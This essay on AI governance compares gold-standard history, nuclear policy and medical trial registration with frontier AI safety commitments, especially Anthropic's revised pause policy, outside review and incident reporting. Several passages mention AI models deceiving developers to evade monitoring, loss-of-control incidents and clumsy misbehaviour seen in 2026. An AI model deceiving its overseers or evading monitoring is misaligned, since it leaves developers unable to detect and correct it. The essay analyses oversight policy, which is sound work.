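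Bordo and Kydland suggest that this record may have helped Britain pay for more of the First World War by borrowing and issuing paper money. The evidence is thin because a century separates the two events, and it doesn't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm to people who lost income in the deflation. Still, keeping the promise was at least defensible in 1821, while the same belief did great damage after 1925. How firmly people hold a belief is therefore a poor guide to whether it is wrong. A better guide is whether they look for a test that could prove them wrong, as the OPERA team did.

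### Fewer trials, and perhaps no second one

Britain could have gone back to gold in 1932 if floating the pound had turned out badly, but a severe AI failure might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. In 1931 people feared leaving gold, and the equivalent fear in AI is of slowing down. A company can undo a slowdown within weeks, although it may never regain a lead it has lost. Carrying on is the choice that might be impossible to undo. Evidence as clear as the evidence that changed the Treasury's mind may come only from the disaster itself.

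Economic historians could also compare two dozen countries that left gold at different dates, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. These companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If Belgium's devaluation had failed, Belgium would have suffered most of the harm, and its neighbours could have learned from it. But if one AI company stopped and another caused a catastrophe, the customers of both would suffer, so comparing the two companies would not show whether stopping was wise.

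AI researchers have one large advantage over historians. They can restart a model from the same point hundreds of times and change a single fact, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas nobody can rerun September 1931 with a different governor at the Bank of England. Claims about how models behave are therefore fairly easy to test, but reruns cannot test the argument that rivals would carry on, because it is a claim about companies and governments.

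Britain also had an alternative ready, because Keynes had worked out much of the policy that the Treasury adopted after leaving gold. People who want AI to slow down disagree about whether to halt development, make companies wait between generations of models, or require tests and better security, and some of the tools they need don't exist yet. When it announced its revised safety framework in February, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible". A halt would give people time to work on such problems, but nobody knows how much time they would need.

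### What a promise is worth

The story of gold can also make every firm promise look foolish. Bordo and Kydland explain why a government may do better by binding itself. Suppose it borrows to fight a war. Once it has spent the money, the easiest way to repay is to print more, so that lenders get back currency that buys less. Lenders can see this coming, so they pay less for the government's bonds. For a bond that promises 100 in a year, they will pay

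100 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the interest rate and *d* is the share of the bond's value that they expect to lose. At an interest rate of 5%, a government that lenders trust completely gets about 95. If they expect to lose a fifth, it gets about 76. To raise 1 million, the trusted government has to promise 1.05 million and the other one 1.31 million. Economists call the problem time inconsistency: the best plan in advance is no longer the best plan once other people have acted on it.

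Bordo and Kydland treat the gold standard as a promise with an escape clause. A government could suspend gold payments during a war if it later returned to the old parity. The clause was simple, and anyone could see whether there was a war. They count any other deliberate departure as a breach, whatever reason the government gives, and they call Roosevelt's devaluation a clear case.

Roosevelt's breach also exposes a weakness in the rule, whose escape clause covered wars but not a worldwide deflation. Governments in the 1930s therefore had to choose between keeping a harmful promise and breaking it. A clause written in the 1920s for that emergency would have given them a third option. But Bordo and Kydland warn against adding many exceptions, because the public then finds the rule harder to understand and starts to doubt that the government means to keep it.

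They also consider what happens when a government changes the rule and says it has learned something. If people believe the government, they behave much as they would have if the new rule had always been in force, but if they suspect the lesson is an excuse, they expect more changes and protect themselves.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, resembled such a rule. It committed the company to pause development if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the required precautions were ready. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise always had an escape clause in a footnote, and that Anthropic had widened it before abandoning the promise:

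| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead with weaker precautions |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2024 | If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent precautions |
| 2026 | In general, above a fixed minimum, unless rivals take stronger precautions or Anthropic has a clear lead |

An exception for emergencies had become the normal rule. Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing precautions. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals, and it publicly grades its progress toward those goals.

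Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later precautions looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive told *Time* that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

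The trouble with measurement looks like a real lesson for Anthropic, because it came from two years of trying. The reason about competitors is less convincing as a lesson, because Anthropic had foreseen that rivals might not follow and had written a clause about it in 2024. That part of the revision looks more like a company discovering that a promise would soon be hard to keep.

The timing partly favours Anthropic, because changing a promise openly before it applies is better than breaking it under pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". But Anthropic also said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it evidently expected the promise to apply fairly soon.

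Some people who had relied on the promise reacted like lenders who suspect an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong forum discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a reader willing to give Yudkowsky credit asked where he had said so in advance. Any critic who claims to have predicted something should be asked the same question.

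Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They still came to prefer the new policy, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. But they also thought that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report acknowledging high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect.

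Anthropic's later conduct counts against the most cynical reading. In November it delayed training its next model, though no commitment required it to. But outsiders can't rely on a voluntary delay happening again. In its July policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research: when it is clearly ahead, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

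The definition of such a model also deserves watching. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic plausibly explains that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. But two months later Amodei warned that models were speeding up the development of their successors, so the wording may soon determine whether outside review and the promised delays apply.

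Before 1914, according to Bordo and Kydland, Sweden's parliament could change the gold standard laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between. Anthropic's board can approve a weaker policy after consulting the trust that oversees the company, and the new version can take effect the day it is published. Anthropic could instead require two votes six months apart for any change that weakens a precaution, with a published outside review between them. A reason that still looked good after six months would probably be a real lesson rather than an excuse. The rule would slow some sensible corrections, so it should not apply to changes that make the policy stricter.

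### What the nuclear comparison has been good for

Writers on AI governance have argued from history before, most often from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear analogy and finds that their arguments rarely depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rival states might behave. Others treat failures in nuclear governance as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and one study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That warning applies quite directly to Amodei's January plan to deny China chips.

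The comparison is least useful as a template. Many authors have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most analyses in the review also stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium and that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

One piece of history can also support several lessons. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Hatz reports that one author found Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous, another cited Soviet spying as proof that secrecy fails, and a third study argued that secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs. The early nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can compare it with one in which Szilárd did not urge secrecy.

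Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons partly because differences are instructive too, since it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is fair when someone is examining a single policy, but a writer who draws a lesson from every similarity and every difference will never discover that the comparison was a bad one. The gold standard offers many more cases than nuclear weapons do, but writers can be tempted to use it in the same way. Someone who starts from the gold standard will look for stubborn officials, while someone who starts from the faster-than-light neutrino result will look for equipment faults like the loose cable behind it.

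### Remedies and what they cost

It is safer to use the history of the gold standard to choose precautions than to make predictions. A precaution against holding a belief too stubbornly is useful even if the belief turns out to be right, as long as the precaution does not require too much effort or disruption.

| Remedy | What it counteracts | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing down beforehand what would count against a belief | Excuses that people find after a failure | Less freedom when circumstances change |
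| Independent investigation of incidents | Organizations explaining their own failures | Staff time and exposure of confidential methods |
| Protection for dissenters | Doubts that people share only in private | False alarms and leaks |
| Outside access | Reassuring measures that insiders chose | More people who could leak or steal secrets |
| Small, reversible trials of the feared alternative | Predictions of disaster that nobody tests | Lost revenue and part of a lead |
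| Plans drafted before a warning shot | Having no alternative ready when opinion shifts | Work on emergencies that never happen |

Some of the best evidence for writing criteria down comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare in advance which outcome they would judge by. Other things changed around 2000, so the new requirement may not explain the whole drop.

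AI companies can do this too. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method for breaking its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded itself, but it had at least set the standard eight months earlier. The most likely flaw in criteria like these is vagueness. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would mean much more if the company listed the findings that would convince it.

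### Investigators and dissenters

Some governments now require companies to report AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the rules. The European Union's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the European definition covers only harm that has already happened, and California's covers a few dangerous events that injure no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

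The attack on Hugging Face might well have fallen outside California's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the clause on deception might not apply because it excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Investigators of AI incidents also depend on the records the company kept, so a reporting law that doesn't require companies to preserve logs will often produce reports that nobody can check.

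People are still an important source of warnings, even at companies with extensive automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Anthropic's July policy lets staff report violations anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. OpenAI also has a procedure for flagging incidents. Neither company has published enough to show whether staff use these procedures or what happens when they do.

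Protection also does little for employees who lack the information they would need to object. The same July update requires Anthropic to give the complete risk report to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic had security reasons for the change, and other staff still get a version with few omissions. But each restriction leaves fewer people who could notice that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The most likely failure is that managers hear an objection and overrule it, as they did before the *Challenger* launch. A company could reduce that risk by requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing before a launch.

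### Outside reviewers

Nuclear power offers an encouraging example of inspection by people from outside the plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their performance. Operators around the world followed their example after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. The operators had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies have a similar interest, but they are also competing to develop technology their rivals would like to copy.

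Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer of a risk report sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold because of the law or its own legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and reviewers may publish their disagreements. In March, Williams and Freund thought the conditions for outside review were too narrow and Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work. The company has since let its oversight trust request a review, which helps.

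Reviewers who depend on a company for access or income may become lenient with it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. It would be safer for a public body to choose the reviewer and pay it from a fee charged to every AI company. This could still fail if only a few organizations have the skills to do the reviews, because each would be hard to replace.

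### Trying a slowdown on a small scale

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a small trial of a step that AI companies say would harm them too much. Nolan reports that the company has said it could extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January. Anthropic could make the trial much more informative by publishing how many large customers left for competitors and which faults its staff found in the extra weeks.

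A short trial can mislead in either direction. Customers may tolerate a six-week delay because they know it will end, much as investors tolerated a floating pound before 1925. A mild result would then be weak evidence about a year-long halt. A bad result might only reflect a rival happening to launch a product during the trial. Lengthening the delay in stages would help, for example 14 days for one model, 30 for the next and 60 for the one after, with the company announcing in advance how large a loss would make it stop. Few companies would accept this on their own, and those that did would probably be the most careful, so the results might not apply to the rest.

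### Whether to count on a warning shot

People who expect warning shots argue that the way AI develops makes early failures likely. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with bad aims may have to act before it is ready or not at all. Current models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so an attempt at something dangerous will often be clumsy enough for people to notice.

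Their opponents include Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that a truly superhuman system would give any warning. Another objection is that people can dispute what a failure shows. If it does little harm, they can call it an easily fixed bug, and if it does great harm, it is no longer a warning. AI's role may also be hard to prove, for instance if someone used it to help design a virus. A frightened government may respond by buying more AI, for instance to defend its computers against AI attacks. Some campaigners add that hoping for a useful disaster is callous and distracts from preventing one.

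In the summer of 2026, models misbehaved in clumsy and visible ways before any of them could cause a catastrophe, as the optimists had predicted. Much of the response was milder than the optimists had hoped, with new evaluators and short delays but no federal law. The incidents could not show whether misbehavior by far more capable systems would also be visible.

Even an optimist about warning shots should hesitate to rely on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that a clear warning comes before a catastrophe, a 50% chance that governments then read it correctly, and a 50% chance that they act on it in time. The chance that waiting works is

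0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Preparation can raise the last two numbers considerably. Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe, and within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Agreement was more urgent because the harm had crossed borders. But the International Atomic Energy Agency also already had experts and lawyers who could draft the texts, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and governments have arguably still done too little to prepare for the next pandemic.

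AI has much less in place. In July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The paper recommended that companies write and practise procedures for escalating such incidents. A procedure like this could have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, when they had to decide whether to stop a suspicious test.

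Governments could draft the larger measures in the same way, including an order to suspend a type of training and an agreement on who inspects the data centres. Drafting costs little compared with a halt, but the plan may not fit the emergency that occurs. The drafters may also treat any incident as a reason to adopt the policy they already wanted. To prevent this, each plan should list some alarming incidents that would not trigger it, and people who oppose the policy should help write the list.
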